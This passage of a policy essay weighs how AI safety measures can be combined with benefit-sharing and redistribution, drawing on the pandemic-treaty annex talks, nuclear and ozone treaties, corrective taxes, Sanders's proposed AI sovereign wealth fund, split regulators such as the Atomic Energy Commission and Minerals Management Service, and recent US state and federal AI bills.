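Negotiators were supposed to present the annex to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, in May 2026, but they needed more time, according to a WHO statement reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They met again in July and September. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reported progress at the September meeting but no final text. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reported on 2 November that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, had joined the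 leadership of the talks. After another two-week session, WHO announced on 13 November that countries were still negotiating and intended to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The annex has therefore delayed the agreement's entry into force. Countries might have started signing in May 2026, but now cannot sign before May 2027 unless the Assembly holds a special session to adopt the annex. The full length of the delay is uncertain because nobody knows how quickly 60 countries would have ratified the agreement.

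Much of the dispute is about whether users of the data would have to promise anything in return. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (2026) reports that developed countries want people to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. A company could then make a vaccine from a sequence without WHO knowing that the company owed anyone a share. Developing countries therefore fear giving up their data with no guarantee of vaccines. A register of users could also improve safety by showing who had obtained the sequence of a dangerous virus, but registration might slow researchers in the first days of an outbreak.

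Other, seemingly technical disagreements affect how much each side gives. Ramakrishnan (2026) covered the September talks in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands. Delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, whether to leave out influenza, which laboratories and databases would take part, and how to set up an advisory group. Some delegations told him that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush.

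The delay also holds up safety measures, because the agreement includes commitments on preventing and detecting outbreaks. Countries could carry out many of these without a formula for sharing vaccines, but the commitments aren't binding until the agreement takes effect. If negotiators had put vaccine sharing in a separate treaty, the safety commitments might already be open for signature.

Developing countries can reasonably reply that many of them waited for COVID-19 vaccines while rich countries bought more than they needed. If they had accepted the duties to detect and report outbreaks first, rich countries would have had less reason to agree to a vaccine-sharing system later. A separate safety treaty might have been ready sooner but attracted fewer of the countries where the next outbreak could begin. The agreement has not yet produced any evidence on whether a separate treaty would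 have protected people better.

### How far the cases can guide AI policy

These cases do not amount to an experiment. People who write about AI treaties cite Atoms for Peace because nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, and the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded. A random selection of treaties would probably include more failures and more obscure agreements. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the same countries had signed the NPT without Article IV, or the Montreal Protocol without its fund.

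Wasil and colleagues conclude that agreements use benefit sharing to encourage participation, and they suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications. Their case studies show that treaty makers often offer benefits, but not that the benefits caused countries to join. The START treaties relied on mutual limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons rather than on aid. Each side let the other inspect its forces because it wanted the other's arsenal limited too. Washington paid for some of Russia's dismantling through a separate programme. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022, so shared interests did not sustain the arrangement indefinitely. Still, if the United States and China both feared losing control of AI, they might accept mutual limits without benefit sharing. The case for offering benefits is stronger for countries that gain less from limiting another country's programme.

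The cases are most useful for working out which conditions made a bargain easier. Four differences stand out.

| | Nuclear energy | Ozone | Pandemics | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for what countries give up | Other energy sources, but nothing equal to a bomb | Other chemicals for most uses | None for samples of a new virus | Safer models for many civilian uses, but not for a strategic lead |
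| Main cost of complying | Giving up a military option | New equipment | Sharing samples without a guaranteed return | Oversight, and perhaps a national programme |
| Danger from what countries share | Training and fuel technology can help build weapons | Little | Little from vaccines, more from samples and sequences | Depends on the form of sharing |
| Detecting a breach from outside | Easier for reactors than for hidden enrichment plants | Possible from the atmosphere | Easier once an outbreak spreads | Easier for large data centres than for what they run |

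Cheap substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol because a country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. An AI agreement could offer a similar substitute to a country that mainly wanted better health care or schooling. If providers supplied a tested medical model, for example, the country would lose little by not training its own. A government that considered AI essential to its defence would have no such substitute, and neither does a country considering a nuclear weapon.

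Payments for compliance also work best when the cost is easy to verify. For example, a country might need $20 million a year for an AI regulator and a testing laboratory, and value its national AI programme at $2 billion. A fund could check the $20 million against invoices, but it could not easily verify the $2 billion, which the government would have reason to exaggerate. Other countries might also announce frontier programmes in order to be paid to stop them. The Multilateral Fund reduced a similar temptation by refusing to pay to convert factories built after a cut-off date. An AI fund could likewise exclude data centres built after negotiations began.

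The nuclear studies are most relevant where the shared benefit could itself be dangerous. Training engineers to build frontier models resembles the nuclear training that worried Fuhrmann, while access to a foreign cloud service, which the provider can monitor and cut off, is more like a reactor that needs foreign fuel. The comparison with reactors is imperfect because a model that seemed harmless when a country received access could become dangerous after a software update or after someone found a new way to use it. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore need to reassess shared systems more often than nuclear suppliers reassess reactor designs.

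Negotiators would also have to decide whether safety commitments should wait for an agreement on benefits. They could let a few rules take effect at once, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents, and make costlier commitments depend on payment. The Montreal Protocol came close to this arrangement. Rich countries began their cuts while the parties were still working out how to pay for cuts in poorer ones. In an AI agreement, countries with frontier developers could accept inspections first. Other countries would gain some protection immediately and could still withhold their own commitments until the promised benefits arrived.

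## Taxes, ownership stakes and agencies that serve both aims

A treaty can offer benefits in exchange for safety commitments. A national legislature can join distribution and safety more closely by creating a single tax, shareholding or agency meant to serve both. Sometimes this works well. When a court orders a careless company to compensate someone it injured, the payment both helps the victim and deters carelessness. Problems arise when a government relies on money that it can collect only while dangerous activity continues.

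### What a corrective tax raises

A company that pays a corrective tax equal to an activity's expected harm goes ahead only if the activity is worth more than that harm. In an invented example, AI companies make 100 risky releases a year, each with an expected harm of $80 million. Every extra $1 million of tax per release leads them to make one fewer release a year.

| Tax per risky release | Risky releases | Revenue | Expected harm |
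|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $0 | $8.0 billion |
| $20 million | 80 | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| $50 million | 50 | $2.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $80 million | 20 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $100 million | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The best tax rate for safety is $80 million per release, which equals the harm each release does. The rate that raises the most revenue is $50 million. At the lower rate, the treasury would collect an extra $900 million, but expected harm would rise by $2.4 billion. Companies would gain $1.95 billion before tax from the additional releases, leaving the country $450 million worse off. A government that wants revenue is therefore tempted to tax a very dangerous activity too little. If each release did only $20 million of harm, the treasury would instead tax too heavily.

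Revenue also falls as the tax reduces releases. A minister who multiplied $80 million by the original 100 releases would expect $8 billion and receive $1.6 billion, so household payments based on that forecast would be four-fifths short of funding. In this example, the revenue at the best rate equals the remaining harm, so fully compensating the victims would leave nothing for anyone else.

IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* makes a more optimistic case for combining the two aims. It suggests that AI taxes could pay for safety research, retraining and unemployment insurance while encouraging safer models, and compares them to the American petrol tax that funds highways. The petrol tax raises money dependably because most people keep driving, but a tax that made companies stop releasing dangerous models would be a much less dependable way to fund unemployment benefits.

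The example also assumes that officials can count risky releases and know how much harm each will do. Faivre and Cen list measurement among the main difficulties of taxing AI, along with uncertainty about who ends up paying. A government could tax computing power because it is easier to measure, but a developer would then owe the same tax on an hour of safety testing as on an hour of reckless training.

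### Liability and harms that no company can pay for

Liability has an advantage over a corrective tax because a court can wait to see what harm occurs. But the payment that compensates a victim may be too small to deter the company. Suppose victims can prove who caused their losses only one time in four. To make the company pay for all the harm it causes, courts would have to award four times the loss in each proven case, and a person who lost $100,000 would receive $400,000. A legislature could instead give $100,000 to the victim and $300,000 to the treasury, which would deter the company just as much without overcompensating the victim.

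No such adjustment works for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $500 million a year. A precaution that removed the danger for $2 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the company more than it saved. Compulsory insurance would increase the money available for damages and give insurers a reason to inspect, but few insurers could cover more than a small part of $1 trillion.

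A government collects a corrective tax before any accident, which avoids part of this problem. Here the tax would be $10 billion a year. A company worth $50 billion could hardly pay that for long, so the tax would work much like a ban. The rate would also depend on a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1%, the right tax would be $1 billion, and if it were 5%, $50 billion. The tax would also raise too little to compensate victims, because collecting $1 trillion at $10 billion a year would take a century. For dangers of this size, requiring tests of the model or prohibiting its release is a better main instrument. Taxes and liability are more useful for ordinary failures that companies can afford to pay for.

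### Tax credits and penalties tied to safety

The legal scholars Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel propose using the tax system to reward AI safety as well as punish danger. Their paper *Racing to Safety* (2026) estimates that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. It proposes a tax credit for safety research, another for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programmes. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), also proposed penalties for non-compliance, including graduated tax surcharges for AI that endangers the public.

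In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) compares the research credit to the American tax credit for developing rare-disease drugs. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on. He thinks AI companies need a similar incentive, and cites OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and, by his account, gave it only 1% to 2%. The customer credit might be worth 10% of the price of a certified AI service. It would also give foreign developers a reason to seek certification, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

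The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable. Arbel would use audits, and argues that companies already have such strong reasons to invest in capabilities that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. This is a good answer to the worry about diversion, but companies could still relabel work they already do. If a company already spends $300 million on work that it could plausibly describe as either safety or capabilities research, a 20% credit would give it $60 million without any new safety research.

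These proposals would do less to redistribute money than the word "redistribution" in the abstract of *Racing to Safety* might suggest. The money recovered from unsafe developers would go to public safety work, and the credits would go to AI companies and their customers. A firm that spent $10 million on certified AI would save $1 million, while a household that spent $200 would save $20. Congress could still adopt the proposals for the safety gain, but it would need another programme to help poorer people.

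Arbel appears to favour that kind of division. AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel* page summarises another of his articles as an argument that powers narrower than nationalisation, such as taxation and a right to pause AI, can deal with problems ranging from inequality to catastrophic risk. A government with both powers could use taxation to reduce inequality and the right to pause AI to prevent a catastrophe.

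### A public half-share in AI companies

The most ambitious plan for a combined instrument is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the government. Whenever the company later issued shares, for example to pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

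The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. The bill defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo among the companies that would have to pay. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

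This threshold makes more sense for raising money than for preventing disaster. A laboratory could train a dangerous model before selling anything, when the public would have no votes in the laboratory. A company with receipts of $199 million would also have a strong reason to stop growing, since its owners would lose half the company if sales rose by another $2 million.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, within the Treasury, would run the fund. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own shares in the companies and could not work for them for five years afterwards. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security. The bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth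 Fund Act*, says one member would have AI safety expertise, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former product manager could qualify.

The commission would use all the shares' voting rights and put as many representatives as it could on each company's board. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, in no order of priority. Board representatives could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

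Each year, Congress could draw 5% of the fund's average value, less administrative costs, for payments to residents and for services such as health care and housing. Congress would have to appropriate the money before it could be spent.

#### The bill's status

The published text has no bill number and leaves the committee's name blank. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Like Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, it will lapse if it has not passed by January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it, but many legislators may object to taking half of the largest AI companies, and the president could veto it.

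It would also face a constitutional challenge. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, cite the argument that taking half a company's stock is confiscating property without compensation, whatever Congress calls it. If the courts agreed, the public would lose both the votes and the dividends, since both come with the shares. A safety regulator created by a separate law would survive such a ruling.

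### What a safety pause would cost

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. If Congress drew the full 5%, it would have $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. If regulators then found a dangerous flaw and paused the most advanced AI development, and share prices fell by 30%, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion. The draw would shrink to $245 billion and each payment to about $720, so a family of four would lose more than $1,200 a year.

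The bill averages the fund's value over the month-ends of a single fiscal year, which would soften the fall only briefly. A longer averaging period would help more.

| Situation | Value used for the 5% draw | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $7.00 trillion | $1,029 |
| Pause lowers values for the whole year | $4.90 trillion | $721 |
| Pause begins halfway through the year | $5.95 trillion | $875 |
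| Pause for the whole year, with a five-year average | $6.58 trillion | $968 |

In an interview for AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders said that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had budgeted for $1,030 would feel a cut of $310 as a loss and would complain to their representatives in Congress. Residents of Alaska, whose oil fund Sanders takes as a model, are used to such swings. According to the bill, their yearly payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

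The payments might also be hard to finance in a good year. Roll Call reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI firms are not profitable. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to give it $350 billion. They could not then spend that money on research, including safety research.

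If dividends fell short, the fund might have to sell shares. Roll Call reports that the bill would not allow this, but the bill's text only prohibits payments from *requiring* a sale. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, warns that a government which sold shares to raise money might eventually have none left. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year to cover the shortfall, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, and the commission would lose votes that it might need to stop a dangerous project.

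### Whether public votes would make companies safer

Supporters of the bill reply that private owners already have a much stronger financial reason to resist a pause. In the example above, an investor with $10 million in AI shares would lose $3 million, while an ordinary resident would lose about $310. Both could die in a catastrophe, but the resident has far less to gain from taking the risk. A commission that voted as residents wished might therefore stop projects that private owners would continue. Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no".

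Whether the conflict of interest matters therefore depends on what the fund is compared with. Public directors would probably care less about profit than the private directors on the same board. But the fund would also give the government a larger financial interest in AI companies' success than it has now. Huddleston and DeHaven fear that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns. Even The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, which welcomes the bill as a start, says that the public would own a profitable but "toxic" asset.

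Other critics fear that the commission would care too little about profit. Reason argues that directors who vote against a company's financial interests will ruin the fund that is supposed to pay the dividends. The bill's text leaves room for both failures. The commission could cite the bill's five goals to justify either stopping a lucrative release or allowing it, so a lot would depend on who the commissioners were.

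The votes would also be less powerful than they might seem. The fund would receive half of every class of shares, which would halve the voting power of a founder who controlled a company through special stock. But half the votes are usually enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. The public directors might therefore be able to stop the release of a model if managers needed the board's approval, but would need at least one ally to intervene if managers could release it on their own authority.

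Another clause could prevent the commission from using its most valuable advantage. A fund that owned half of every leading developer would profit whoever won the AI race, so it would have little reason to want any of them to hurry. It might persuade them all to slow down together, which achieves much more in Gan's model than one company slowing alone. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies, and a shared testing period that delayed every company's products might break this rule. American Action Forum worries instead that directors with identical goals will coordinate competitors anyway and that nobody will be able to enforce the ban. Congress could settle the matter by allowing coordination on safety but not on prices.

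#### Separating the votes from the money

Sanders's bill draws on a proposal by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) in *Sharing the Algorithm*. They too would tax AI companies in stock, but would give the public only limited governance powers. In an article that Avi-Yonah quotes, they argue that under such a tax a company could no longer report large profits to its shareholders and none to the tax authority, and that the Treasury would share investors' interest in preserving the value of the shares. That shared interest helps with collecting revenue but is a problem for safety, because preserving the value of the shares may mean letting a release go ahead.

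Avi-Yonah thinks regulatory control is the best reason for the government to take a stake. He recommends a *golden share*, which lets its owner control certain decisions without owning much of the company. The British government used golden shares in privatised utilities, and the American government has one in US Steel. A golden share pays no significant dividend, so a safety body that held one would have no income to protect. Congress could pay households through a tax or a fund of ordinary non-voting shares.

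Politicians might still avoid using the veto. Avi-Yonah warns that voters may blame the government if a company it partly controls causes great harm, and that this could make politicians reluctant to take a stake. The same fear might make politicians more careful once the government has a stake. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has found, in reports quoted in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, that political interference in state-owned companies makes it unclear who is responsible. A golden share limited to a published list of safety decisions would leave less room for such interference than a seat on every board.

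The American government has already been buying stakes without any such limits. It had acquired them in more than 20 companies by June 2026, according to Huddleston and DeHaven. After it took a stake in Intel, two former officials who ran its semiconductor programme asked whether policymakers would act as national stewards or as corporate shareholders.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has twice broken up an agency because it was supposed to prevent accidents in an industry while also promoting that industry or collecting money from it. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and a 1954 law made it responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from it. The commission had no fund to protect and paid no dividends, so its history can be used to examine the effect of a double mandate separately from the effect of revenue.

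By the early 1970s there was a good deal of evidence against it. In 1965 the commission received an updated study of how much damage a reactor accident could do. The results were worse than those of a 1957 study, and the commission did not publish them until 1973. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission was not properly applying environmental law to new reactors. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts disputed its standards for the emergency systems that cool a reactor. An agency charged with promoting nuclear power had obvious reasons to behave like this, but it is hard to prove that a separate regulator would have done better with the science of the time.

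Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's inquiry, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new regulator and that its staff were too preoccupied with licensing plants to give enough attention to overall safety. Many of them had come from the old commission and still worked as they had before the split, even though their legal mandate had changed.

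A regulator responsible only for safety can also be too cautious. Nuclear companies and many legislators came to believe that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was too slow and had no reason to care about the electricity the country went without. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. A safety-only AI agency could face similar pressure if its reviews delayed useful medical systems.

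### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service is a closer precedent for Sanders's fund because it handled money. The Interior Department set it up in 1982, after an inquiry found that the government was failing to collect much of what oil companies owed for drilling on public land. The agency leased areas of seabed, collected the payments and enforced the safety rules for offshore drilling. Oil and gas became one of the federal government's largest sources of income other than taxes.

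On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and oil flowed from the well for nearly three months. The national commission that investigated blamed the immediate disaster on mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. But it also found that from the beginning the Minerals Management Service had a financial incentive to promote drilling that conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe. Industry opposition and sceptical political appointees had repeatedly delayed or blocked stricter safety requirements. The agency was also short of money and expertise. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and none of its directors had significant training in petroleum engineering or drilling safety.

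These findings support the worry about revenue, but they do not show that revenue caused the explosion. A regulator with no royalties to collect could also have lacked inspectors and deferred to the industry. Separate investigations by the Interior Department's inspector general found that some royalty staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one safety inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

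The department divided the agency's work among three offices in 2010 and 2011, one for revenue, one for leasing and one for safety. The officials who approved and inspected wells no longer collected royalties. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement.

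The safety and leasing offices also still reported to the same assistant secretary, so the conflict moved up to that official. The national commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, with a director on a fixed term and funding from fees on the industry. Fees set to cover the cost of inspections do not grow with the industry's profits, so the regulator gains nothing when a risky project succeeds.

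The commission in Sanders's bill would have some protections that the Minerals Management Service lacked. It would publish its votes, its members would have fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Its running costs would come out of the fund, but even a $200 million budget would be less than 0.01% of the fund's $7 trillion, so a fall in share prices would not threaten its staff. The pressure would come from the payments, because every resident would know how much the AI fund had paid. Oil royalties went mostly into general government accounts, where few citizens noticed a bad year.

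## What happens when AI bills combine the two aims

A fund or agency that serves both aims requires legislation, and campaigners disagree about whether combining the aims makes that legislation easier to pass. Some believe that demands about jobs, wealth and electricity bills attract supporters whom warnings about catastrophe would never reach. Others think these demands tie safety advocates to allies who will reject the compromises needed to pass a safety law. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, makes the fullest case for the second view.

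### The search for allies

There are few AI safety advocates. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco, which about 200 people attended, as the largest AI safety protest in American history. Six months earlier, hundreds of people had gone to a planning meeting about one data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. The township then paused data centre development for six months, and the developer withdrew the project.

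In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with larger constituencies. He says Congress will write AI laws with or without them, and that those laws will leave out the concerns of anyone who stays away. Spending is not an easy substitute for allies. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in 2026 even though a safety group spent millions of dollars supporting him.

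An alliance can also cross party lines. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the conservative strategist Steve Bannon joined progressives, unions and faith groups in a declaration of 34 principles for AI, and that one of its themes was avoiding concentrated power. But principles are easier to agree on than a bill, because agreeing to them doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

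In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that a popular movement would stay focused on safety. He argues that the measures that would reduce the danger change as the technology does, while a mass movement tends to hold on to its original demands. Its members also cannot see whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen, whereas road safety campaigners can see whether deaths have. Causes with clearer goals could therefore take over the movement. Leicht would prefer several narrow organisations, each speaking for its own constituency on a subject such as work or copyright. These could still ally in support of a safety measure without sharing a platform.

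Whether a distributive provision helps a bill pass depends on how many votes it gains and loses. Suppose a safety bill has the support of 45 Democratic senators and 12 Republicans, three short of the 60 votes it needs. Adding a tax on AI companies gains the votes of eight more Democrats. The bill then has 61 votes and can pass if the tax drives away four Republicans, but only 56 if it drives away nine.

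In that second case, all 53 Democrats could pass the tax separately through budget reconciliation. The eight who had held out might then support the safety bill, giving it 65 votes. But they might lose interest in the safety bill once they had the tax, so separating the bills could leave safety advocates without bargaining power.

Safety advocates cannot rely on left-wing allies alone. Lau and colleagues report that the Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans from January 2027, so a bill that cannot use reconciliation will need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House.

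### California's public computing cluster

California has twice combined the two aims in one bill. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public and for people who could not otherwise afford enough computing power.

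Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of considering how people used them. His veto message did not criticise CalCompute, the computing cluster the bill proposed. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the plan for CalCompute but had lighter safety duties. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors.

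Both bills included the cluster, so it cannot explain why one failed and the other passed. The change in the safety duties is a more likely explanation, though the companies and the governor also had another year to consider what they would accept. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document with little information about how the company reduces risk, and gives xAI as an example.

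SAG-AFTRA, a powerful union that represents actors, endorsed SB 1047 even though the bill contained nothing about actors' pay or digital copies of actors. This is some evidence that a union may support a safety bill without getting a distributive provision in return.

CalCompute also shows how little a distributive provision may deliver. SB 53 did not fund the cluster, and that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature does. A 14-member consortium would then design the cluster, preferably for the University of California, and report by 1 January 2027. The safety duties apply whether or not anyone builds the cluster. An unfunded promise is easy to add to a bill because legislators can vote for it without raising taxes or cutting another programme.

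New York kept its computing project out of its safety law. The state's 2024 budget helped fund Empire AI, a computing consortium of universities and research institutions, which received more than $400 million in public and private commitments. The legislature passed the RAISE Act the following year without a computing provision. New York's separate project got its money sooner than the other state's, but the governor had also made it a budget priority.

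Illinois's SB 315 is similarly narrow, and the two laws show that legislatures can regulate frontier developers without including distributive measures. But their narrow scope has not made them especially strong. Bullock points out that developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, and that the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits. Auditors may then compete for clients by being less demanding.

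### A halt on building data centres

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, combines the aims much more tightly. No company could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed one or more laws to meet the following conditions:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
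- Workers must benefit from AI's economic gains, through policies to prevent job losses and to share AI companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres must not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. They must create union jobs and receive no subsidies, and the communities affected must have the power to reject them.

The halt would end only if Congress met all of these conditions and expressly lifted it. If Congress created a strict system for approving models but no way to share the wealth, construction would remain illegal. The bill does not specify how much wealth companies must share or how many jobs the government must protect, so legislators could argue for years about whether they had done enough.

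A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot prevent another from changing an ordinary statute. The conditions' main purpose is political. *Understanding AI* suggests that the halt would give local opponents an immediate reprieve and give campaigners for safety, children and workers leverage over what came next.

But not all of these groups would want the leverage to work. Someone who wants no data centre near her home would benefit if negotiations over sharing wealth never ended. A safety advocate who had secured model testing might be ready to lift the halt while a union was still waiting for protection against job losses, so each group could end up defending the halt to help win another group's demand.

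Sanders and some of his supporters see this breadth as a strength. His office described the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) welcomes local resistance to data centres as the outline of a diverse working-class coalition. Sanders also brought union leaders together in April to press for the moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

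Unions do not all have the same interests, though. Construction workers build data centres, while office workers may lose their jobs to the systems inside them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that the two groups are increasingly on opposite sides. The bill's union jobs requirement could reassure construction workers about later projects, but they would lose work during the halt, which would stop current projects as well as new ones.

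Supporters disagree about the danger, too. The technology journalist Brian Merchant told *Understanding AI* that Sanders's remarks about human extinction alienate some people on the labour left, who think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. Cathy Rogers of the research organisation Social Change Lab says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the climate movement can hold very different groups together because they share an overall goal. A halt on construction could give AI's critics a common goal for a while, but they would still disagree about what should end the halt.

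The bill's effect on safety would be indirect. It would not prohibit a company from training a more dangerous model in a data centre it already has. A shortage of computing power could slow development, but it could also encourage companies to build abroad. To prevent construction abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

Read literally, the export ban also applies to countries that don't meet the economic conditions. A country might have to share its AI companies' wealth and require union jobs in its data centres before it could buy American hardware for them. Few countries could satisfy this form of linkage, and the distributive conditions would exclude some that already had good safety rules. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, describes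 the ban more narrowly, as applying to countries without equivalent safety and environmental laws.

The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, said the legislation was unlikely to advance in either chamber. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley was sympathetic, saying it reflected "the real concern people have".

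### Safety duties in return for preemption

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June 2026, offered a different bargain. Frontier developers would accept federal safety duties, and in return states could not regulate AI model development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and submit to audits every six months. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

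The draft also had some distributive measures. It would have funded scholarships and AI courses, collected more data on layoffs and set up a research hub to study AI's effects on workers. It would have written into law a national programme that gives researchers access to computing power. None of these measures would have paid displaced workers or given employees more power over their employers. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the workforce provisions, while union leaders opposed the draft.

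Leicht, who liked the draft, blames its reception partly on an alliance from the year before. Safety groups had joined unions, child safety groups and populists to defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which senators removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The allies could all defend state laws without agreeing on what those laws should say. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that most of them would never accept preemption in return for narrow safety rules, so the alliance that had defeated the ban could not easily help to pass a good law.

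#### What the opponents said

Some of the unions' statements support Leicht's account. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said she would applaud serious regulation but would not accept "any attempt to tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. She opposed preempting state rules on developing AI as well as on using it. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

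Other opponents seemed more open to a different deal. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". A bill that left those laws alone might address part of her complaint. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that the government would lack the staff to enforce the new rules.

Safety groups also had reasons of their own. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the audits but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said states needed to be able to respond to new harms while Congress stalled. A safety advocate could hold either view without considering what allies wanted.

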